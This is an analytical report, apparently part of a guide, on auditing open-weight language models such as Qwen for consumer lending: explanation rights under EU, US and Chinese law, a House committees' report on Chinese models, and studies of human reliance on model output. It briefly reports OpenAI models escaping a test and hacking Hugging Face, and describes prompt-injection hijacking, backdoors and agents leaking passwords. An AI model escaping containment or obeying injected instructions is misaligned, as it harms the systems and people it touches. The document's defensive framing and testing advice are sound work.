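In a December 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing an automated score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. This limits the argument, which companies sometimes make, that software only advises and a member of staff decides. The rules on automated decisions therefore probably still apply to a lender whose loan officers nearly always accept the model's recommendation.

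On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union explained in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* what people are entitled to know about automated decisions. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court's press summary of the ruling, the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. The Court suggested telling people how far different data would have changed the result. It rejected handing over an algorithm as an explanation, because few people could understand it.

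The Court's suggestion is a counterfactual explanation, which the lender can produce without Alibaba's records or a map of the model's features. But the word "actually" matters, because a letter based on the model's reasoning trace would misdescribe the decision, since the trace left out the time out of work.

The Court also ruled that a company that wants to withhold part of an explanation as a trade secret must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. That procedure works for information the company has. Dun & Bradstreet did the scoring itself, so the case didn't address what happens when a developer in Hangzhou holds the information. Since the GDPR holds the lender responsible for how it uses personal data, a lender would probably fail if it argued that only the developer knows how the model reached a decision. If a lender can't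 work out why its software rejects applicants, it should stop using the software for those decisions.

A second law, the new Consumer Credit Directive, is more specific. Górski (2026) points out in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that the directive applies whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision. The consumer can then ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. The directive requires member states to apply these rules from 20 November 2026. Because a directive works through national laws, the lender has to check the Austrian version.

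The AI Act has its own right to an explanation, in Article 86. If a decision based on an Annex III high-risk system has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, that person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right does not help the applicant in Vienna, for two reasons.

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for the right to an explanation. The Digital Omnibus didn't change that date, but it postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore concludes that, in practice, the right has to wait until 2 December 2027. An applicant's lawyer could argue that Article 86 already applies because Annex III lists credit assessment, though that reading would make the postponement partly pointless.

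The other obstacle is that Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law doesn't already provide the right. Górski concludes that the Consumer Credit Directive replaces Article 86 for credit scoring. Because of the words "to the extent", Article 86 could still fill some gaps in the directive, for example when a self-employed person applies for a business loan.

| EU rule | Date | Does it help the applicant in December 2026? |
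|---|---|---|
| GDPR rights on automated decisions | 25 May 2018 | Yes |
| Developers' duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for older models | No, they concern documents about the model |
| Explanations under the Consumer Credit Directive | 20 November 2026, through national law | Yes, if Austrian law provides for them |
| Article 86 of the AI Act | 2 August 2026 formally, 2 December 2027 in practice | Probably not |
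| Duties for Annex III high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 | No |

### Is a justification enough?

Górski argues that lenders should give applicants a legal justification instead of a technical explanation. When researchers showed lawyers text in which software had highlighted the passages that influenced a result, the lawyers didn't know how to interpret it. We ask judges for the facts, the rules and an argument that connects them, because we can challenge those. On this view, a bank should justify refusing a loan in the same way and leave feature weights to its engineers.

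Górski is right about what applicants can use, but a justification can be as unfaithful as a reasoning trace. If the lender's staff cited only the salary to justify the refusal, the model would keep penalising people for time out of work, and none of them would know to object.

The comparison with judges is also incomplete, because a judge who gives written reasons must be able to reach the result from them, and a higher court can overturn the judgment if they don't support it. When staff write reasons after a model has decided, nothing makes the model follow them in later cases. The lender can fix this by testing whether the stated reasons changed the model's answer, or by having a loan officer decide the case afresh on those reasons, with real freedom to disagree with the model.

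### What Alibaba may have told the Chinese authorities

Chinese regulators may already have some of the records that the lender lacks. China's Interim Measures for generative AI require security assessments and registration, and Article 19 lets inspectors make a provider explain the sources, size and types of its training data, its labelling rules, and how its algorithms work. The provider must also give inspectors technical help if asked.

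Foreign customers have no access to this. The officials involved must keep trade secrets confidential, and the public register of algorithms contains only brief descriptions. The Measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so a company that only publishes weights for users abroad may have had nothing to register.

Even with full access, the lender might learn little about its own problem. A technical standard that China published in 2024 for these assessments calls for a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse. This test measures a lot about how the model handles political content, but it doesn't check whether the model marks people down for six months out of work.

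Chinese law gives borrowers in China a right similar to the European one. Under Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, people can demand an explanation of an automated decision that significantly affects them, and can refuse a decision made only by software. The organisation handling the person's data must provide the explanation. A Chinese bank that used Meta's Llama would be in much the same position as the Viennese lender using Qwen.

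### The refusal in Vienna

The lender generally has one month to answer a request under the GDPR. Most of what it needs is within its reach:

| Question | Must the lender tell the applicant? | Who can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Did software take part in the decision? | Yes | The lender |
| Which personal data did it use? | Yes | The lender, from the text it sent to the model |
| How did the data affect the result? | Yes, in terms the applicant can understand | The lender, by changing the application and rerunning the model |
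| Can a person look at the case again? | Yes | The lender |
| Which past loans did the fine-tuning use? | Not loan by loan | The Tallinn company, and the lender if its contract gives it access |
| Did the penalty for time out of work come from fine-tuning? | No, but the lender needs to know to fix it | The Tallinn company or the lender, by running the same tests on the original Qwen3-32B |
| What did Alibaba train on and reward? | No | Only Alibaba |
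| Did Alibaba see this behaviour in its own tests? | No | Only Alibaba |

A letter that meets these duties could be quite short:

"We use software to assess loan applications, and it recommended that we refuse yours. It used your age, income, employment history and account balance, and the size of the loan. Your income of €35,000 and your six months out of work last year counted most against you. With an income of €50,000, or with no time out of work, it would probably have recommended approval. You can ask a member of our staff to reassess your application, tell us anything we should take into account, and challenge our decision."

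The lender can write the letter without Alibaba's help, but to rerun the decision it needs to have kept the exact version of the model, the system prompt and the text of the application.

Writing an honest letter may also reveal that the decision was unlawful. Under the Consumer Credit Directive, lenders must assess creditworthiness using relevant and accurate information about a person's income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. If the tests had shown that the applicant's surname affected the model's decision, explaining this well would not have fixed the problem. The model also sometimes approved the identical application, so to describe the procedure "actually applied" in full, the lender would have to say that a rerun might have gone the other way. The lender should make the model's answers consistent before it sends any letters.

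If the lender broke the GDPR and this harmed the applicant, the applicant can claim compensation from the lender. The lender can try to recover the money from the Tallinn company under their contract, but has little hope of recovering any from Alibaba, because the Apache licence disclaims warranties and, with limited exceptions, liability. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software in products sold after 9 December 2026, wouldn't help the applicant because it compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for a missed loan.

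### What an American lender would have to do

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires American lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. Regulation B, which implements the Act, gives a lender 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If the lender refuses, it must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. It isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

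The official commentary on Regulation B requires the stated reasons to describe the factors the lender actually considered and to include every principal one. A notice that mentioned only the salary would therefore be wrong in Chicago for the same reason as in Vienna. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of employment" could be a complete reason in Chicago, where the applicant would learn considerably less than in Vienna.

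The commentary on Regulation B suggests ways to pick the principal reasons, such as finding the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average. That suits a traditional scorecard, which assigns points for each factor. A language model doesn't score factors separately, so the lender has to measure each one's effect through experiments. The regulation has no exception for models that are hard to explain.

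American bank supervisors have also long expected banks to control the risks of the models they use. The Federal Reserve and another bank regulator set out the basic approach in guidance issued in 2011. Banks should keep an inventory of their models, have people who didn't build a model check it, and ask outside suppliers for evidence of how they developed and tested theirs. If a supplier keeps the details secret, the bank should rely more on its own tests. A bank that downloads a free model may have no supplier to ask, but it can test the model far more thoroughly than one whose details are secret. Agencies can revise such guidance without new legislation, so a bank should confirm which version its supervisor applies and whether it covers generative AI.

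Government buyers face rules about a model's origin. The defence authorisation act signed in December 2025 requires the Defense Department to keep AI from DeepSeek and its parent company High-Flyer off its systems, subject to waivers, and restricts how defence contractors use that AI. Texas banned DeepSeek's app from state government devices in January 2025. Rules about an app or a named company don't clearly cover a model derived from that company's and released under another name, and a contractor may not know that its product contains one.

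### The House committees' report

In November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees proposed going much further. Andrew Garbarino of the Homeland Security Committee and John Moolenaar of the select committee on China had spent seven months investigating why American companies use Chinese open-weight models. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, the investigators requested documents and received briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Staff reviewed company records, including internal evaluations of the models. The committees also received classified briefings, consulted AI developers and security executives, and held closed meetings with agencies, industry and academics. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), they examined the models' origins, data and training, and whether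 the United States offers companies a good enough alternative.

The chairmen reached five main findings:

- Companies across the American economy already use Chinese open-weight models, but much of this use is hard to track.
- Companies choose them because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best models, and there is no American open-weight model that competes on both price and performance.
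- Much of the Chinese developers' apparent progress comes from distilling American models.
- China is giving models away as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent on them, and has begun to charge.
- The risks are growing, and the models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss.

The first finding is probably right, though three companies are too few to show how common the practice is. If use is hard to track, nobody can count it reliably, including the committees. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises Congress on China, provides some independent support. It found in March that Alibaba's Qwen models had the largest family of derivatives on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. But people all over the world use that site, and many of them are hobbyists.

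The fifth finding is also fair, but it applies to every open-weight model whose developer withholds its training records, including American ones.

Two of the chairmen's points are weaker. They write that each product made from a Chinese model carries the original's "training and behavior". But some derivatives of Chinese models have kept the original's censorship and others, such as CTGT's, haven't, so a buyer has to test the derivative. The chairmen also cite attacks on South Korean banks in which the attacker reportedly used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This is a serious example of misuse, but it doesn't show that using DeepSeek itself endangers a company. Attackers could have downloaded the same model even if no American company had ever used it.

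The chairmen had also reached many of their conclusions before they saw the evidence. In a letter to Airbnb at the start of the investigation, they wrote that companies using these models were "importing an architecture designed to serve the Chinese state", according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation Into National Security Risks* (2026). Part of the final evidence is in a classified annex, which outsiders can't check.

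The chairmen make 12 recommendations under five headings: build an American alternative, know what is running, share information about threats, impose costs on illicit distillation, and set durable rules with allies. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists some of the specific proposals:

- start an American open-weight AI initiative
- set a standard for establishing where models come from
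- create an "AI bill of materials", a list of the AI components in a product
- evaluate Chinese models systematically
- bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure

The proposed bar on federal contract work suggests that no such general rule existed yet. None of the three companies immediately responded to Smalley's request for comment.

### Objections from defenders of open models

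In July, four months before the report, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) argued against an outright ban. American companies have good reasons to use Chinese models because they are cheap, run on a company's own hardware and are capable at security work. When OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own machines and went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, without sending sensitive data to anyone.

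That is a strong objection to banning the models everywhere, and it weakens the chairmen's worry about data security, since a company that runs the weights on its own machines doesn't need to send data to the model's developer. It is a weaker objection to the chairmen's proposal, which would let most private companies keep using Chinese models. Hugging Face could still have done its analysis, unless it was working under a federal contract, but a power company investigating a similar attack might not have been able to.

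Others dispute how much distillation contributed to the Chinese models. Uren quotes Dean Ball of OpenAI, who didn't think it could explain Kimi K3's performance. Ball's view is somewhat more credible because OpenAI has an interest in saying the opposite. If distillation matters less than the chairmen believe, stopping it won't slow Chinese developers as much as the chairmen hope.

Mark Montgomery, a security expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, defended the report to Smalley, arguing that companies and utilities will ignore security to save money. The report's account of why companies choose these models is consistent with that concern, and it also explains why a ban without a cheap alternative would be expensive for the companies it covers.

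### Keeping an inventory of models

The AI bill of materials is the most useful proposal for an auditor, and it doesn't depend on accepting the chairmen's view of China. A company can't retest a model after someone finds a flaw in it if the company doesn't know that it uses the model. The Viennese lender's inventory might have this entry:

| Item | Record |
|---|---|
| Base model | Qwen3-32B from Alibaba, with the commit hash and file digests |
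| Changes | Fine-tuned in Tallinn on 5,000 lending decisions, with the date and the digests of the new files |
| Running system | The host in Frankfurt, the precision of the weights, the system prompt and the settings |
| Purpose | Recommending decisions on consumer loans, with the name of the manager responsible |
| Tests | What the auditor tested, on which version, and what the results were |
| Access | The contract clauses that entitle the lender to information from the Tallinn company and the host |

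The lender should negotiate the access clauses before signing, because afterwards the Tallinn company has little reason to hand over its training examples. It should also ask for notice of every change to the model, since a new version can make the audit and the wording of the lender's refusal letters out of date.

An inventory's accuracy depends on what suppliers disclose. If the Tallinn company had bought its model from another firm under a new name, it might unknowingly leave Qwen off the list. The lender can check a declared origin by comparing weights, if its contract gives it access to them. A rule requiring every supplier to declare the base model would help most with honest companies that have never thought to ask where their model came from. The rule should cover Llama and gpt-oss as well as Qwen.

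## Deciding how far to trust an audited model

Once the lender in Vienna has an inventory and audit results, it still has to decide how much its loan officers should rely on the model. That should depend on how often the model is right at this job and what happens when it is wrong. The officers may instead trust it because it writes clearly, or distrust it because it is Chinese.

People can trust a model too much or too little. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines overreliance as accepting a wrong output, or handing an AI system a decision it shouldn't make. On underreliance, *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites a study of 249 people in which those who overestimated their own ability tended to reject advice they should have taken.

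Researchers measure whether people's trust in a model is well placed by comparing how often people accept its right answers with how often they accept its wrong ones. Someone who accepts every answer or rejects every answer has a gap of zero between the two rates.

### Whether explanations help people judge answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 American adults eight factual questions each and showed them answers from a fictional model called Theta. Half the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither. The researchers picked questions that most people in a pilot had got wrong.

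In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied answers that people can't easily check. They showed high-school graduates DeepSeek-R1's answers to problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged four right answers and four wrong ones and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Each of the five groups of 25 people saw something different alongside the answers.

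| Experiment | Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim | Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Kim | Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Kim | Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Kim | Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |
| Palod | Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| Palod | Reasoning trace | 75% | 54% |
| Palod | Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% |
| Palod | Argument that the answer is right | 74% | 58% |
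| Palod | Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

In Kim's experiment, explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. When Theta was wrong, an explanation raised people's average confidence from 4.9 to 5.5 out of 7, while the share who got the question right fell from 22% to 17%. Sources worked better. They raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, even though people clicked on them only about 28% of the time.

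Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their own numbers don't support this. People who saw the full trace had the same 21-point gap between the two rates, and summaries also moved both rates in the right direction. The samples are small too. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so for the fall from 54% to 47%:

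z = (0.54 − 0.47) ÷ √(0.505 × 0.495 × 2/100) ≈ 1.0

Chance could easily explain that. Arguments for and against are worth trying, but this experiment doesn't establish that they work better than a trace.

People were poor judges of what helped them. They found the one-sided arguments helpful 83% of the time and the traces only 57% of the time. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, although half of all the answers were wrong.

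*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to loan screening. In it, 320 people predicted either someone's income bracket or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a table of facts and GPT-4o's prediction, and three-quarters also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations made people follow the model more often, whether it was right or wrong, but had no significant effect on their accuracy. The participants were members of the public who learned the right answer after every case, whereas loan officers have more experience but rarely get such feedback.

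According to research cited in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, explanations can help if they show people where the model's reasoning differs from their own. They are less likely to reveal what the model left out. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people's trust mainly followed whether they agreed with the model's verdict, even when its reasoning was flawed, and that they rarely noticed missing steps. A loan officer who reads a fluent reasoning trace about an applicant's salary is therefore unlikely to notice that it never mentions the applicant's time out of work.

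### How a model's origin affects trust

To separate a model's reputation from its behaviour, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, told 403 American adults that they would debate either the American "DiscoveryAI" or the Chinese "ZhengheAI". Both were GPT-4o, instructed to argue against the person's view on government surveillance or social media.

Before the debate, people rated the "Chinese" model about a quarter of a standard deviation lower than the other model on caring about users and being honest, but equal on competence. After three rounds, people had moved about 10 points on a 100-point scale towards the model's position, and the label made no significant difference. The study could rule out all but a small effect. However, it left out anyone who forgot the model's name or country, and its debates were about opinions, so it doesn't show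 whether the label would change how people act on a loan recommendation.

People outside the United States also distrust foreign models. *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (Huang, Jia and Pan, 2026) reports that, among 405 Chinese users surveyed, those with more trust in institutions also felt more trust in DeepSeek relative to ChatGPT. In a poll of over 18,000 people in 15 countries by the consultancy Public First, people trusted models from their own country most, according to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*.

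Some people choose a model according to the risk they want to avoid. In Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust?*, a Chinese student says she uses DeepSeek to keep her data from the American government, but uses ChatGPT to complain about her university so that the Chinese government won't find out. Choosing this way is more sensible than trusting or distrusting a country's models for everything.

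Openness is harder to study because it also brings practical benefits. Meinhardt and colleagues rank it, along with performance, near the top of the factors people consider when choosing a model. But buyers may want an open model because they can adapt it and run it on their own machines, whether or not they trust its developer.

### What adoption figures measure

Adoption figures mostly reflect price and usefulness. In January 2026, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2 scored the same on one combined benchmark, but Kimi cost $1.20 per million tokens and GPT-5.2 $4.81, according to USCC. In ITPro's *Should businesses consider using Chinese AI models?*, a manager at the security company Forescout said the "price gap, not parity on trust or security" was behind developers' shift to models like these.

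People also use models they distrust. In *The AI Trust Report*, Laughlin (2026) found that the share of Americans who don't trust AI at all rose from 27% in August 2025 to 36% in May 2026, although chatbot use had been growing. In the Public First poll, most people who distrusted American models still used ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

The figures don't measure use very well either. Fortune (2026) reported that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads in a Hugging Face study, but a company can download a model once and run it millions of times. Spending data can miss such use entirely. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb has paid Chinese developers nothing, though it runs customised Qwen models on American servers to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.

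Many users seem to care more about where a model runs than where it was made. In *US and European users open to Chinese AI models like DeepSeek*, Jiang reports a survey by the consultancy Artificial Analysis in which 71% of American and 87% of EU respondents were willing to use Chinese models. More than half would do so only on non-Chinese infrastructure.

### Are openness and origin good reasons for trust?

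Supporters of open models compare them to open-source software, where anyone can look for faults. Outsiders have found many faults in open-weight models, including DeepSeek's vulnerability to hijacking. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports a different argument from Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, that open models prevent a concentration of power. Her argument is a reason to want open models, but it doesn't show that any particular model is reliable.

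Sceptics reply that people can read source code but can't read weights in the same way. Harman Kaur of the security company Tanium told IT Brew that buyers need rigorous evaluations because they can't inspect the training data. Hugging Face also hosts over 100,000 derivatives of Qwen, far more than anyone could audit thoroughly. Openness is therefore little reason to trust a model until somebody competent has tested it and published the results.

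Closed models are even harder for outsiders to check. Palod and colleagues point out that the leading developers of these models show users only what seems to be a summary of the reasoning. But a developer can still give an auditor of its choice access to its records, so a buyer with a detailed audit of a closed model may have better evidence than a buyer with an unaudited open model.

The argument about origin is harder to settle. The House Homeland Security Committee says that a model brings its developers' priorities and assumptions into a company, and that Chinese developers increasingly answer to Beijing. It compares Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE equipment, which spread through American networks because it was cheap and worked, and which Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove. Chinese industry experts quoted in *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash*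 (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, call the committees' scrutiny politically driven.

A model's country of origin predicts some of its behaviour. In Pan and Xu's study, the Chinese models refused far more questions about Chinese politics than the American models did. But origin predicts other behaviour badly. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compared models' answers to a standard moral questionnaire with those of Chinese and American participants. Models from both countries answered more like the Americans, and the Chinese models were no closer to the Chinese participants than the American models were. The result of a good test should replace a guess based on origin.

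Tests for backdoors are weak, so people can still disagree after an audit about how much a model's origin matters. Suppose a buyer thinks that a foreign model has a 1% chance of containing a backdoor and a domestic one 0.1%. Both pass a test that catches half of all backdoors and raises no false alarms. The buyer's estimates fall to about 0.5% and 0.05%, so the foreign model still seems ten times as risky. A critic can fairly object that no public evidence supports the two starting figures, though the buyer can fairly reply that people running a hospital or power grid shouldn't wait for such evidence.

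A model's origin is therefore a reasonable cause for caution where a failure would be disastrous and nobody can limit the damage, but it is a much weaker reason to reject a model that summarises documents on a company's own machines.

### Matching reliance to the evidence

A deployer can work through the decision in four steps:

1. List what could go wrong in this particular job, and how serious each failure would be.
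2. Next to each failure, write down which audit result bears on it and how strong that result is.
3. Restrict the model's data, network access and authority until the remaining risk is acceptable.
4. Decide in advance which changes will require a new audit.

Ordinary errors and deliberate attacks need different treatment in the third step. For ordinary errors, the deployer can use the 3 ÷ *n* limit on the error rate after *n* error-free tests:

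undetected errors per year ≤ cases per year × (3 ÷ *n*) × share of errors that checks miss

A model's average behavior can't be used to judge the risk of an attack, because the attacker chooses when it happens. The deployer should assume that the model will at some point do the worst thing its permissions allow, then remove any permission that makes the result unacceptable.

Suppose the housing office uses an offline model to summarise 10,000 letters a year. The main danger is a summary that leaves out something important, such as a disability. If the office finds no serious errors in 600 test letters and its staff catch 80% of errors, it should expect at most 10,000 × 0.005 × 0.2 = 10 undetected errors a year. To lower that limit to two, it would need 3,000 test letters with no serious errors, or better checks. The test letters should include every language that applicants use.

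Without a network connection, the model can't send the letters to anyone, regardless of who trained it. The office should block the connection in the operating system and give the software read-only access to the letters. A hidden instruction in a letter could still distort its summary, so the office also needs to test whether such instructions can hijack the model. Each summary should link to the passages it relies on. Because people often don't click on such links, staff should have to read the original letter before they turn anyone down.

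A coding agent with network access reads web pages and other people's code, any of which could contain an attacker's instructions. It could leak passwords, install malware or write code with a hidden flaw. The most relevant audit results are hijacking tests on the exact weights and tools the company uses, and a comparison of the model's token probabilities with those of a trusted base model. Neither result can rule out attacks that the auditors didn't try.

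The company should run the agent on an isolated machine with no customer data, give it passwords that expire within hours and let it connect only to approved sites. Even an approved site may let the agent upload files, so the company should block uploads where it can. These limits apply to American models too, since OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face while being tested (CBS News, *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*, 2026).

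Isolation limits the agent but not the code it writes, which will later run on the company's real systems. Someone other than the agent has to approve each change, and should check new network addresses and outside software especially closely. If the company can't do that review, it shouldn't let the agent work on systems where a flaw would be serious.

If a model ranks loan applicants, cutting it off from the network does almost nothing to prevent harm, because the harm comes from its influence over decisions. The lender needs to change the surname, postcode or time out of work on many applications and check whether the ranking changes. It should also shuffle the order of the applicants in the model's input, since that order may affect the ranking.

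The lender can't fully measure the model's accuracy, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. It can partly address this by having officers decide a random share of applications without seeing the model's ranking, then investigating the cases where their decisions differ from the ranking.

Marusich's results suggest that loan officers may simply follow the model, even though having them make the final decision is the usual safeguard. The lender can test this by adding 50 invented applications that the model has clearly ranked wrongly to the officers' regular work. If officers correct only 20 of them, they catch about 40% of such errors, give or take 14 percentage points, and the lender shouldn't rely on them to correct the model. It could then use the ranking only to decide which applications to read first, with a deadline for reading all of them. The lender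 would still have a legal duty to explain refusals.

### When to audit again

An unchanged copy of the weights computes the same things next year, but everything around it can change. Most changes require repeating only part of the audit:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New weights, including further fine-tuning | The whole audit, starting with a comparison of the old and new versions |
| A new host, precision or setting | Identity checks and a fixed set of test prompts, then further tests if the answers differ |
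| A new system prompt or chat template | Behavioural tests for the job |
| A new tool, data source or permission | The list of what could go wrong, and hijacking tests |
| New kinds of applicants or documents | Tests on a sample of them |
| A published flaw in the model or its base | A test for that flaw |
| Staff start accepting almost every answer | Invented cases with known errors |

The deployer also needs a plan in case a new audit goes badly. DoorDash told the House investigators that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months, IANS reports. A lender facing that delay would have to either keep using a model it had just found to be unfair or stop lending. It should keep an alternative ready, even if that means having officers read every application for a while.
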